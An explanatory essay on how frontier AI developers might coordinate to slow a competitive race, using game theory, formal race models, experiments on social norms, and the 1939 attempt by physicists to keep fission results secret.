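# How AI Researchers and Firms Can Coordinate to Slow a Competitive Race

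## Why AI developers race and what coordination means

Race dynamics arise when each competitor moves faster, or spends less on safety, because it expects its rivals to do the same. In artificial intelligence, the competitors are frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. At the end of 2026, the American ones include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Chinese developers' open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are closing the gap. Coordination here means any arrangement, from an unwritten professional rule to a signed agreement, through which competitors slow down together when none would do so alone.

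Any of these companies could, in principle, slow its own work tomorrow. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes three pressures against doing so: competition to build ever more powerful models, a White House that does not want to lose its edge over China, and the potentially record-breaking stock offerings that Anthropic and OpenAI are planning, although OpenAI has put its own off beyond 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reviews the prospectus for Anthropic's offering and puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. He interprets its core business plan as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not get there. A firm that believes this has reason to fear even a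 short delay, since a rival that gets there first could use its AI systems to widen its lead.

Journalists often call the result a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the term for a situation in which AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but any laboratory or country that slows down alone risks losing. Whether the label fits matters because a prisoner's dilemma and its close relative, the assurance game, call for different remedies. A small example with invented numbers shows the difference.

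### Two firms, two choices

Suppose two firms each choose once whether to hold back or race, without first seeing the other's choice. Each cell gives firm A's payoff, then firm B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers can stand for profit or anything else the firms want more of. If B holds back, A gets 7 by racing and 5 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing gets A 2 more whatever B does, so A races. B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 2 when both could have had 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff to a lone racer, R the reward for mutual restraint, P the payoff when both race and S the payoff to a lone restrainer. Here that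 is 7 > 5 > 2 > 0.

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual racing is an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped on its own would reduce its payoff from 2 to 0. Mutual restraint is not, because either firm could raise its payoff from 5 to 7 by racing. Trust doesn't help in this game, because A would do better by racing even if it were certain that B would hold back.

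If there is a way to catch a firm that races alone and impose a penalty of 3, that firm's payoff drops from 7 to 4 and the other payoffs stay the same. Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, because a firm that breaks away now gets 4 instead of 5. But mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because a firm that stops alone drops from 2 to 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Restraint is each firm's best choice if and only if it is confident enough that the other will hold back.

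How confident is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the probability, in A's judgment, that B holds back.

- Holding back is worth 5p + 0(1 − p) = 5p.
- Racing is worth 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p.
- Holding back is better when 5p > 2 + 2p, which means 3p > 2, or p > 2/3.

A firm that can't predict whether its rival will race or hold back, and treats both as equally likely, expects a payoff of 2.5 from holding back and 3 from racing. So it races, even though it would prefer that both hold back. In the encyclopedia's terms, racing is the "risk-dominant" equilibrium because T + P (here 6) exceeds R + S (here 5).

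A bigger penalty lowers the threshold. If a firm that races alone loses f, the same algebra gives a threshold probability of 2/f, which is one half for a penalty of 4 and one fifth for a penalty of 10. The threshold never reaches zero because the penalty applies only when one firm races and the other holds back. If both race, neither is in a position to complain about the other.

The risk of losing control of what it builds can deter a developer as a fine would, because the developer bears some of the danger itself. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that once catastrophe is likely enough, building alone is worse for a developer than nobody building, and the race becomes an assurance game. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the switch comes at a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, because the expected gain from winning (0.9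 × 1) then equals the expected loss from catastrophe (0.1 × 9). The essay notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Musk have both given probabilities of 10 percent or more, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said only that the figure is "not zero". Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, also doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish actor. One reader of the LessWrong essay objected that real decision-makers do not weigh the outcomes this way. An executive who expects advanced AI to save him from dying of old age may put a very high value on getting it soon, which pushes the game back towards a prisoner's dilemma. Whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game therefore depends partly on how dangerous they think their own work is and on what they personally hope to get from it.

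Repeated competition can also penalize racing. AI companies release model after model, so each can respond to a rival's racing by racing too. Using the first table with no fine, suppose each firm holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. A firm that races first earns 7 in that round and 2 in each later one, while continued restraint earns 5 every round. If there is always a probability d of another round, restraint is at least as good as racing when 5 ≥ 7(1 − d) + 2d, or d ≥ 0.4. Recursive self-improvement could undermine this penalty, because a firm that expects the next round to settle the contest does not expect later rounds in which its rival could retaliate.

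### What people inside the industry can change

Insiders can try to change four parts of the example: the payoffs, each firm's beliefs about its rivals, what the firms can observe about each other, and who is in the game.

Apart from penalties, insiders can also change payoffs by reducing the loss to a firm that holds back alone. If customers or investors stood by such a firm, so that its payoff was 1 instead of 0, the required confidence would fall from two thirds to one half, with the penalty on the lone racer unchanged at 3.

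A firm's beliefs about its rival can change whether it races, even if the payoffs stay the same. A firm that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to hold back expects 3.0 from holding back and 3.2 from racing. At 70 percent, it expects 3.5 and 3.4, so holding back becomes the better choice. Public statements are the easiest way to try to raise this estimate. For example, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing at all costs seems "absurd" once one takes in the stakes. Such statements are weak evidence, however, because a firm that meant to race could make them just as easily. In the original prisoner's dilemma, no belief about the rival makes holding back worthwhile, so talk can't help until something changes the payoffs.

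A penalty deters racing only if others can detect the violation. The expected penalty of 3 could be a loss of 6 with a one-in-two chance of detection. If the chance of detection drops to one in four, the expected penalty falls to 1.5, the lone racer keeps 5.5, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, pointed out that choices differ greatly in how easily others can observe them. A resignation in protest is visible, people can reveal or conceal a vaccination scar, and it may be impossible to prove whether someone fouled a public pond, even if he wants to show that he did not. A training run inside a company's own data center seems closer to the pond than to the resignation. Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping its promise, is meant to make such training runs easier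 to observe.

If a single racer can ruin things for everyone who holds back, a firm needs more confidence in each rival as the number of rivals grows. A firm with three rivals needs to be two-thirds confident that all three will hold back, which means a little over 87 percent confident in each if they decide independently. Some arrangements can work without everyone. Schelling defined k as the size of the smallest group whose members come out ahead by restraining themselves even if nobody else does. Ship owners who want a lighthouse need only enough subscribers to spread the cost. Whalers who respect a quota are in a harder position, because if enough other boats hunt without limit, the whalers who hold back gain nothing by it, however many of them there are.

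Those who stay outside a working coalition are free riders, who benefit from others' restraint without restraining themselves. Members of Schelling's coalition may resent them but can tolerate them as long as the members still gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a worse kind of outsider, which the philosopher Philip Pettit calls a foul dealer. Pettit's example is the one party that keeps its weapons when all the others disarm, which can leave the others worse off than if nobody had disarmed. In the table above, the lone restrainer gets 0, less than the 2 it would have had in an open race, so its rival is a foul dealer. American worries about China are mostly of this kind, and a coalition that could tolerate a few laggards may still not form if its potential members fear being overtaken and dominated.

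### Common knowledge, norms and focal points

If every researcher at every laboratory thinks the pace is reckless but assumes the others are content with it, nobody has reason to expect restraint, and their private concern does little for coordination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes mutual knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, from common knowledge, where everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. In its simplest example, each student in a class knows that the teacher will be late but may think she is the only one who does. When one student says so aloud, the students learn that the others know it too.

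In the assurance game, each firm holds back only if it expects the other to, so its choice depends on its guess about what the other firm expects. A public declaration can settle these guesses at once, whereas even many private conversations might leave each firm unsure what the other has heard.

A norm is a rule people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri develops a fuller version of this definition in her chapter *The Rules We Live By*, and stresses that people are willing to follow a norm only if enough others do. She argues that a norm turns a game of mixed motives, such as a prisoner's dilemma, into a coordination game when people expect enough others to comply, and that they otherwise go back to playing the original game selfishly. Her definition also explains why people often do things they morally disapprove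 of. In some countries, bribery is widespread even though most people condemn it, because hardly anyone expects others to refuse.

Norms can also fail without being broken, when people avoid the situations in which they apply. Bicchieri retells an anthropologist's account of the Ik, a starving hunter-gatherer people who had strong rules about sharing and returning favors. They mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help, and hunted in secret so that nobody could ask for meat. An AI company could similarly evade a norm such as "stop when a test shows danger" by putting off the test.

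People also need to settle on the same rule, and Schelling's idea of a focal point helps explain how they can. A focal point is an option that stands out so plainly that each party expects the others to pick it, even when they cannot talk. In the interview *Thomas Schelling* (Steelman, 2005), Schelling recalled asking people in the 1950s where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two had not agreed on a place. Many of the students he asked chose the information desk at Grand Central Station, because students' trains came in there. Later students almost never gave that answer, which shows that focal points depend on shared experience and can stop working over time.

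Schelling thought the same mechanism worked in explicit bargaining, where something has to lead the parties to expect the same outcome. In a slowdown, "no training above this size" is probably more likely to stand out than "30 percent slower than you would otherwise have gone", which no outsider could calculate. In a related example, Schelling told Steelman that the Eisenhower administration repeatedly described nuclear weapons as weapons like any other. Officials under Kennedy and Johnson treated them as fundamentally different, and their statements helped build the consensus that using them was taboo. Schelling thought this consensus may have restrained Nixon in Vietnam.

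### Conditional promises and shared words

Schelling's example of hockey helmets shows why individual promises are not enough. After a blow from a stick injured the brain of Boston player Teddy Green in 1969, his teammate Don Awrey vowed to start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but he did not. Another player admitted that it was foolish not to wear one, but said he didn't "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league required helmets. According to the Taipei Times (2005), players almost always favored such a rule when they voted by secret ballot.

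A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back if named others do the same. It can work even in the original prisoner's dilemma, without a fine. Suppose A can bind itself to do whatever B does, and B knows this. B can no longer get 7 by racing alone, or 0 by holding back alone. It has to choose between 5, if both hold back, and 2, if both race. As Mowshowitz reads its stock filing, Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access) on its own, but makes the rest of its proposals for slowing down conditional on their applying across the industry. Some theorists are more hopeful about going first, and UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a model in which one firm's credible commitment to caution leads its rivals to slow down too.

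The difficulty is for a company to bind itself. David Hume imagined two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Each needs the other's help with the harvest, but the one who receives help first has nothing further to gain by returning it. The other foresees this and refuses to help first, so both lose part of their crop. Conditional promises between AI companies run into the same problem if one has to stop before the other. They can also stall. If two firms each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep racing forever without breaking their word. The firms can avoid this by agreeing to stop on the same date or in response to the same trigger.

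But the parties have to understand a trigger's wording in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on common knowledge illustrates this with a waiter who spills gravy on a guest and admits that he was at fault. His admission creates shared understanding only if he can count on the guest to take his words as he intends them.

Suppose two developers promise to stop when AI does "most of the work" of building its successor. One counts the share of code that AI writes. By that measure, Anthropic had passed the mark by June 2026, when it disclosed that its own model wrote more than 80 percent of its internal code, according to Axios. The other developer measures how much AI speeds up research, and may think the mark is years off. The first stops and gets 0. The second continues, keeping its promise as it understands it, so no penalty applies and it gets the full 7. The ambiguous wording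 has therefore restored the prisoner's dilemma. Although both firms were sincere, each now has reason to think the other acted in bad faith, and neither will easily reach two-thirds confidence again. An agreement to stop has no content until the firms agree on definitions and tests.

### Who does the coordinating

Individuals coordinate mostly through norms and visible personal acts. Researchers can decline certain projects, sign statements, criticize colleagues or resign, as an Anthropic researcher did in September 2026 with a public warning. These acts influence what employers believe about their own staff and their rivals' staff. But researchers cannot make promises on a company's behalf, and a company may be able to replace those who leave.

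Firms, unlike individual researchers, control budgets, training runs and release dates. A promise between firms can therefore change the race directly, but it also does more damage if it fails. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. This made their stated views common knowledge but did not by itself commit any of them to a particular act. Each firm may still worry that a rival will press ahead if it slows, and the two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) starts from this worry. Firms that agree to limit what they produce may also face antitrust challenges, because antitrust law exists to stop competitors from doing that for profit.

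A government can broker an agreement between rival firms without passing a law. It can convene them, have them make the same promise in the same words on the same day, and raise the prospect of inspection or regulation if they break it. In the terms of the example, this changes beliefs, observation and payoffs together. A government can also oppose a slowdown, and Huamani and Chan list pushback from President Donald Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated one. It can also only coordinate the companies it can persuade or compel. The AI company employees who petitioned Washington in 2026 asked it to back an international framework, because an agreement confined to American firms would leave out China's developers.

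## What models and experiments say about leaving a race

The firms in the two-firm example could only hold back or race. Real developers also decide how much safety to give up for speed, and those that want to stop must decide whether to wait for their rivals. Formal models of these decisions show what would make a race easier to leave, and in some of them better information about rivals makes the outcome worse.

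### Cutting safety to finish first

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a weaker team can try to catch a stronger one by taking fewer of them.

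The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent, however careful the losers were. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, the model treats a disaster as equally bad for every team, which would make sense if the disaster led to a complete ban on the technology.

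Suppose there are two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, neither knows how capable either of them is, and both start with a safety level of 0.8. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster is now 1 percentage point higher, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams keep cutting safety until they reach a level of 0.5, where the two are equal. Each team still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster is now 50 percent. Each expects a payoff of 0.25, half of what it would have had if both had stayed completely safe.

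For n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the same reasoning gives a safety level of μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller. With μ = 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, e = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, e = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **2 teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
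| **5 teams, e = 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous, because a team that will probably lose anyway risks little by cutting corners. The danger falls when teams are less hostile to each other, because each has less reason to stop its rivals from winning.

When every team knows where the others stand, the size of the leader's lead determines how much safety it can choose and still be sure of winning. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2. If it chose 0.3, the runner-up could win by dropping its own safety just below 0.1, and would prefer that risk to losing. Close races are therefore the most dangerous, and teams behave more safely when they don't know the race is close.

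The danger also depends on the technology. If μ is 2, so that capability matters more relative to corner-cutting, two teams with e = 1 face no risk when they know neither team's capability, a 33 percent risk when each knows only its own, and a 42 percent risk when they know both. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing the number of teams through mergers, and reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. But each team in their model makes a single choice about how carefully to build, so it cannot decide not to build or respond when a rival holds back.

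### Stopping when a rival might not

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can stop racing. They begin with remarks made at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

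In their model, each of two firms improves its technology at the same speed until it stops, and a firm that stops cannot start again. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as either firm is still improving its technology, a disaster may wipe out both firms' profits for good. Once both have stopped, that risk disappears, and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

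If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends without an agreement. At some point the risk of continuing outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm whose rival has already stopped. A firm that stops at that point can count on its rival to stop too, so neither goes further.

Fudenberg and Koh then remove this certainty. News of a stop arrives after a random delay, and each firm suspects that its rival may be irrational and never stop. A firm's trust is the probability it gives to its rival being rational. The outcome depends on how high that is:

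- With low trust, no firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- With intermediate trust, two outcomes are possible. Rational firms may all stop at the same moment, or they may race forever. Each will stop if it expects the other to stop with it, but neither will go first.
- With high trust, going first becomes worthwhile, and racing forever becomes less likely as trust grows. If the odds that a rival is rational are twice what going first requires, two rational firms race forever at most one time in four.

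In the paper's running example, disaster comes after an average of one period of racing. If news of a stop takes an average of two periods to arrive, the formulas give an intermediate range of about 9 to 17 percent. These thresholds, which are not estimates for AI companies, are low because stopping together in the example is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever, so even a small chance of it justifies a gamble.

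When firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped racing, stopping first is safer, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it is also less risky for a firm that has agreed to stop on a certain date to keep racing until it sees that its rival has stopped, and if both firms do this, neither stops.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a firm that thinks its rival is about 8 percent likely to be rational (odds of 0.09). The payoffs are multiples of the firm's current profit per period. "Keep to the date" and "wait and see" assume a rational rival stops on the agreed date. "Go first" and "race forever" assume the rival races until it sees the firm stop.

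| Average delay | Keep to the date | Wait and see | Go first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4 periods** | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| **1 period** | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| **Half a period** | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

The agreed date for stopping can hold only if the average delay is above about 2.3 periods. With a delay of four periods, for example, keeping to the date is better than waiting. Between about 0.56 and 2.3 periods, as with a delay of one period, nobody stops, because waiting is better than keeping to the date and stopping first is worse than racing. Below about 0.56 periods, stopping first is better than racing. With a delay of half a period, it is slightly better, and a rational rival will follow.

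Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the paper in *Import AI 468* as support for sharing and verifying information, much as in nuclear arms control. His reading fits most of the model, but two firms that barely trust each other could do worse with slightly better monitoring than with poor monitoring. In the running example, this happens only when each firm thinks the other is between about 7 and 12 percent likely to be rational. Below about 5 percent, going first is not worthwhile, however fast detection is.

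### Slowing down without stopping

Fudenberg and Koh's later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms speed up and slow down, so it allows for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Safety research advances at a steady speed, slower than the firms' top speed, and a disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research. The firms can avoid all risk by advancing no faster than safety research.

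Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, each unit of a firm's own progress adds 2 to its profit growth, and each unit of its rival's progress subtracts 1. A firm that slows to the speed of safety research gives up half a unit of progress per period. This lowers its profit growth by 1 if it slows alone, but by only 0.5 if its rival slows too. Suppose also that being ahead of safety research carries a constant risk of disaster per period. If this risk is below 0.5, mutual pacing cannot last. If it is above 1, mutual racing cannot last. Between those values, either can last, as in the assurance game. In one simulated case from this middle range, a firm with a slight lead slowed down while its rival raced on, and ended up only 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start.

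Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm gives up less speed by pacing. Secrecy makes pacing harder. If rivals see a model only when a company deploys it, the company can race unnoticed until then and keep its lead even if its rivals then start racing too. In the middle range, mutual pacing may last only if the delay between building and deploying a model is short enough. The paper suggests that embedded evaluators could help by reporting on internal models before release.

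The models reach different results about information partly because they deal with different kinds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn who is ahead but cannot reward restraint, so they can use the knowledge only to decide when to cut corners. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they learn whether a rival has broken its word and can respond. A report on a company's unreleased AI models could easily reveal both how far ahead the company is and whether it has kept its word. Public warnings raise a similar problem. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a warning that reaches a competitor as well as its intended audience. If an evaluator reported only whether a company had kept to an agreed limit, rivals would learn less about its progress and have less reason to race.

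### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five factors that make it easier for AI companies to cooperate. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. Each factor corresponds to a term in the two-firm example and to something in the race models:

| Factor | In the two-firm example | In the race models |
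|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | p, the probability that the rival holds back | The probability that the rival is rational |
| **Shared upside** | R, the reward for mutual restraint | The profits both firms keep if they stop together |
| **Low exposure** | S, the payoff to a lone restrainer | What a firm loses if it stops and its rival goes on |
| **Low advantage** | T, the payoff to a lone racer | Enmity, and the lead a firm can build in secret |
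| **Shared downside** | P, the payoff when both race | The risk of disaster while the race continues |

In the assurance game with a penalty of 3, a firm had to be two-thirds confident that its rival would hold back before it would do the same. Raising either R or S by one point, or lowering either T or P by one point, reduces the required confidence to one half. Insiders can therefore work on whichever factor is easiest to change. Askell and colleagues suggest correcting misconceptions about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet ethical and safety standards.

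Cooperation in the paper means that companies maintain an acceptable level of investment in safety. They can do so and still compete on research, so the paper only indirectly supports the idea that they could agree to slow down. The paper also acknowledges that the advantage of being first, which drives the race, may be weak in AI, since latecomers can often learn from the leader's research at little cost. Drug companies also profit from speed, yet they have not cut safety to a minimum. The paper's most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe products expensive, which reduces T in the table.

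### How large a minority has to be

Trust between companies also depends on what people in the industry regard as normal. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how many people it takes to change a group's habits. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs of participants looked at a picture of a face and each entered a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Participants saw only their own and their partners' choices and did not know how large the group was, but every group soon settled on a single name.

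The researchers then added confederates who kept pushing a different name. In five groups, the confederates made up 21 percent of the members or less, and an average of 6 percent of the other participants were using the new name by the end. In the other five, the confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, and most of the other participants switched in every group. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

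A quarter can be enough because people judge by recent experience. The participants behaved roughly as if they each remembered their last dozen encounters and chose the name most likely to match. Some happened to meet several confederates in a short time and switched, which made everyone else more likely to come across the new name.

Centola and colleagues stress that the 25 percent threshold is not universal. Earlier simulations had suggested 10 percent, and studies of women in corporate leadership had suggested 30 or 40. Ten groups is also a small sample. The bigger problem with applying the result to AI is that the new name worked just as well as the old one once others used it, while a company that holds back gives something up.

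The cost of restraint makes it harder to start a new norm. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that moving first is often costly even when people share reasons to change. In the game in *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms*, a player who keeps to the old norm gets 100 points, while one who adopts the new norm alone gets 20. The cost of restraint also makes it harder to keep a new norm going. Nobody in Centola's groups could gain by going back to the old name after everyone else had switched. But in a prisoner's dilemma, the last firm still racing gains the most, so no committed minority is large enough to win over self-interested rivals. In the assurance game with a penalty of 3, a firm that met its rivals at random would hold back only if about two thirds of them already did.

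Costly norms can still take hold if the danger is great enough. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* reports a 30-day experiment in which people had to cooperate to avoid a collective loss. A higher risk led to stronger norms, which eroded less when the risk changed. If AI developers are like these participants, a norm of restraint that forms while the danger seems high could last even if their view of the danger later changes.

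### Whether it is easy because few people decide

Everyone in Centola's experiment had equal influence, but in AI a few people have far more than the rest. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks why these few find it so hard to coordinate. She names Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who all say that AI poses a huge risk and all keep building it. She doubts that anything would stop them if they decided together to pause. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiating alliances. She accepts that China's leader would have to agree too, but asks what the obstacle is and questions whether he is beyond persuasion by reason or incentives.

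The two-thirds threshold from the assurance game partly supports her. With five decision-makers, each would need to be just over 90 percent confident in each of the other four. That is a lot of confidence, but people who can meet in one room might reach it. With ten rivals, each decision-maker would need to be 96 percent confident in each of the others.

An obvious objection is that the number of companies would grow. A pause by the leaders would give other companies time to catch up and a reason to try. Grace's list of four already leaves out Meta and the Chinese developers. Chief executives also answer to investors, and during a pause Anthropic would still have to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy. Governments can also obstruct a pause.

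Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from it until 1939, even though infections were killing huge numbers of people. Countries with very different cultures have also held back from cloning humans, without any explicit agreement as far as she knows. She also points out that if the United States would slow down were it not for China, then China could propose that both slow down and expect the United States to agree.

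These examples show that restraint can spread without a treaty, but few people expected human cloning to bring wealth or military dominance. Grace's argument is strongest for a short pause, which a handful of leading developers could probably start quickly, before newcomers caught up. A pause lasting years would also require the cooperation of investors, governments and new developers.

### How talk of a race can cause one

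Grace also thinks people cling to the idea of a race even when the incentives do not support it. To show how much depends on the assumptions, she describes a game in which building AI costs 1 and a lone builder takes 10 from the other player. If building is otherwise safe, each player should build regardless of what the other does. If building by either player also carries a 50 percent chance of destroying everything, in which case each loses 10, each player should make the same choice as the other. In this second game, a player should hold back only if it is more than 80 percent confident that the other will.

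Talk can set off a race by lowering a company's confidence in its rival. A company that is 85 percent confident in its rival holds back. If commentators, investors and its own staff keep saying that everyone is racing, its confidence may drop to 75 percent, and then it builds. The rival sees this and builds too, which makes the claim true. Askell and colleagues similarly warn that treating companies as if only profit motivated them can be self-fulfilling. Their own analysis makes this assumption, although they do not find it plausible.

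A company may be wrong to race even if it is sure its rival is racing. Grace built a simple model in which the rival puts all its effort into capabilities and half the benefit of the company's safety work spills over to the rival. With a 7 percent chance that unsafe AI causes doom, and some further risks, the company did best by putting all its effort into safety. It was then certain to lose, but making the winner safer was worth more to it than winning. Grace says the model probably isn't very good, and other plausible numbers favor racing.

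The self-fulfilling argument does not apply in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company's beliefs about its rivals don't change its best choice. If a rival is racing, pretending otherwise could lead a cautious company to hold back alone. The argument is therefore a reason to be accurate about both what rivals are doing and what they would do if others held back, since a rival may be racing only because it expects everyone else to.

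## Scientists who held back their own work on fission and recombinant DNA

In the spring of 1939, a few physicists tried to persuade rival laboratories to stop publishing results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. They failed, but a year later they succeeded in the United States by working through the journals. In 1974, biologists asked one another to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and as far as anyone knows every laboratory complied. The physicists continued their research but hid the results, while the biologists stopped some of their research. In both cases, anyone who held back risked losing credit for a discovery to a rival who did not.

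### Szilard's appeal to his rivals

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about nuclear weapons since the mid-1930s, when he realized that a chain reaction might release the energy in atomic nuclei. If a nucleus struck by one neutron gave off two, these could strike two more nuclei, and so on. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs Szilard's response from letters and interviews. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work. They also disliked secrecy, and when he patented his ideas they suspected him of wanting money.

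In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. This process, fission, could sustain a chain reaction only if it released enough neutrons. When Szilard proposed secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while he himself took it to mean taking precautions as if the danger were real.

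On February 2, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that physicists in New York might decide to withhold results on neutrons and that he would cable if they did. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, as he thought every nuclear physics laboratory was, but he didn't mention secrecy. No cable followed, and in mid-March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

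The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to Physical Review, the main American physics journal, on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to delay printing.

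News of the French paper reopened the argument. Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the important figure, the number of neutrons per fission. He also expected Joliot to agree to stop publishing if Columbia stayed silent, because Columbia could read his results without revealing its own. But this disadvantage to Joliot would take months to build up, and he would get credit for a discovery as soon as he published it.

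On March 31, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French with a proposal. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. This made it easier for physicists to hold back their work, because they would still get credit for their discoveries and keep learning from one another.

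Support came quickly. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised to help, and the organizers had reason to expect cooperation from the British journal Nature. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, or that physicists could keep such a secret, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait before publishing. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and John Tate, the editor of Physical Review, joined the effort. The American offer was conditional. Eugene Wigner explained to a colleague in Britain that American scientists were willing to cooperate but knew they could lose out if they held back papers while others published. The main group that had not yet joined was in Paris.

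### Why the Paris group published

Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. His team also had practical reasons, which Weart draws from their later recollections. They expected nuclear power much sooner than a bomb, and thought they might have trouble raising money to develop it if others published first. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting. This doubt was reasonable, since the plan required them to trust every other laboratory at once, though a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the pact more plausible. They also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of German hands.

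A journalist made matters worse with an American news release that wrongly described the French discovery as confirming one the Carnegie group had already announced. The Carnegie physicists had actually seen the few neutrons that appear seconds after fission, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by themselves. Around April 5, the French cabled that the plan was "very reasonable" but came too late, and cited the news from Washington. Szilard explained the mistake the next day, but Joliot replied that he favored publishing immediately.

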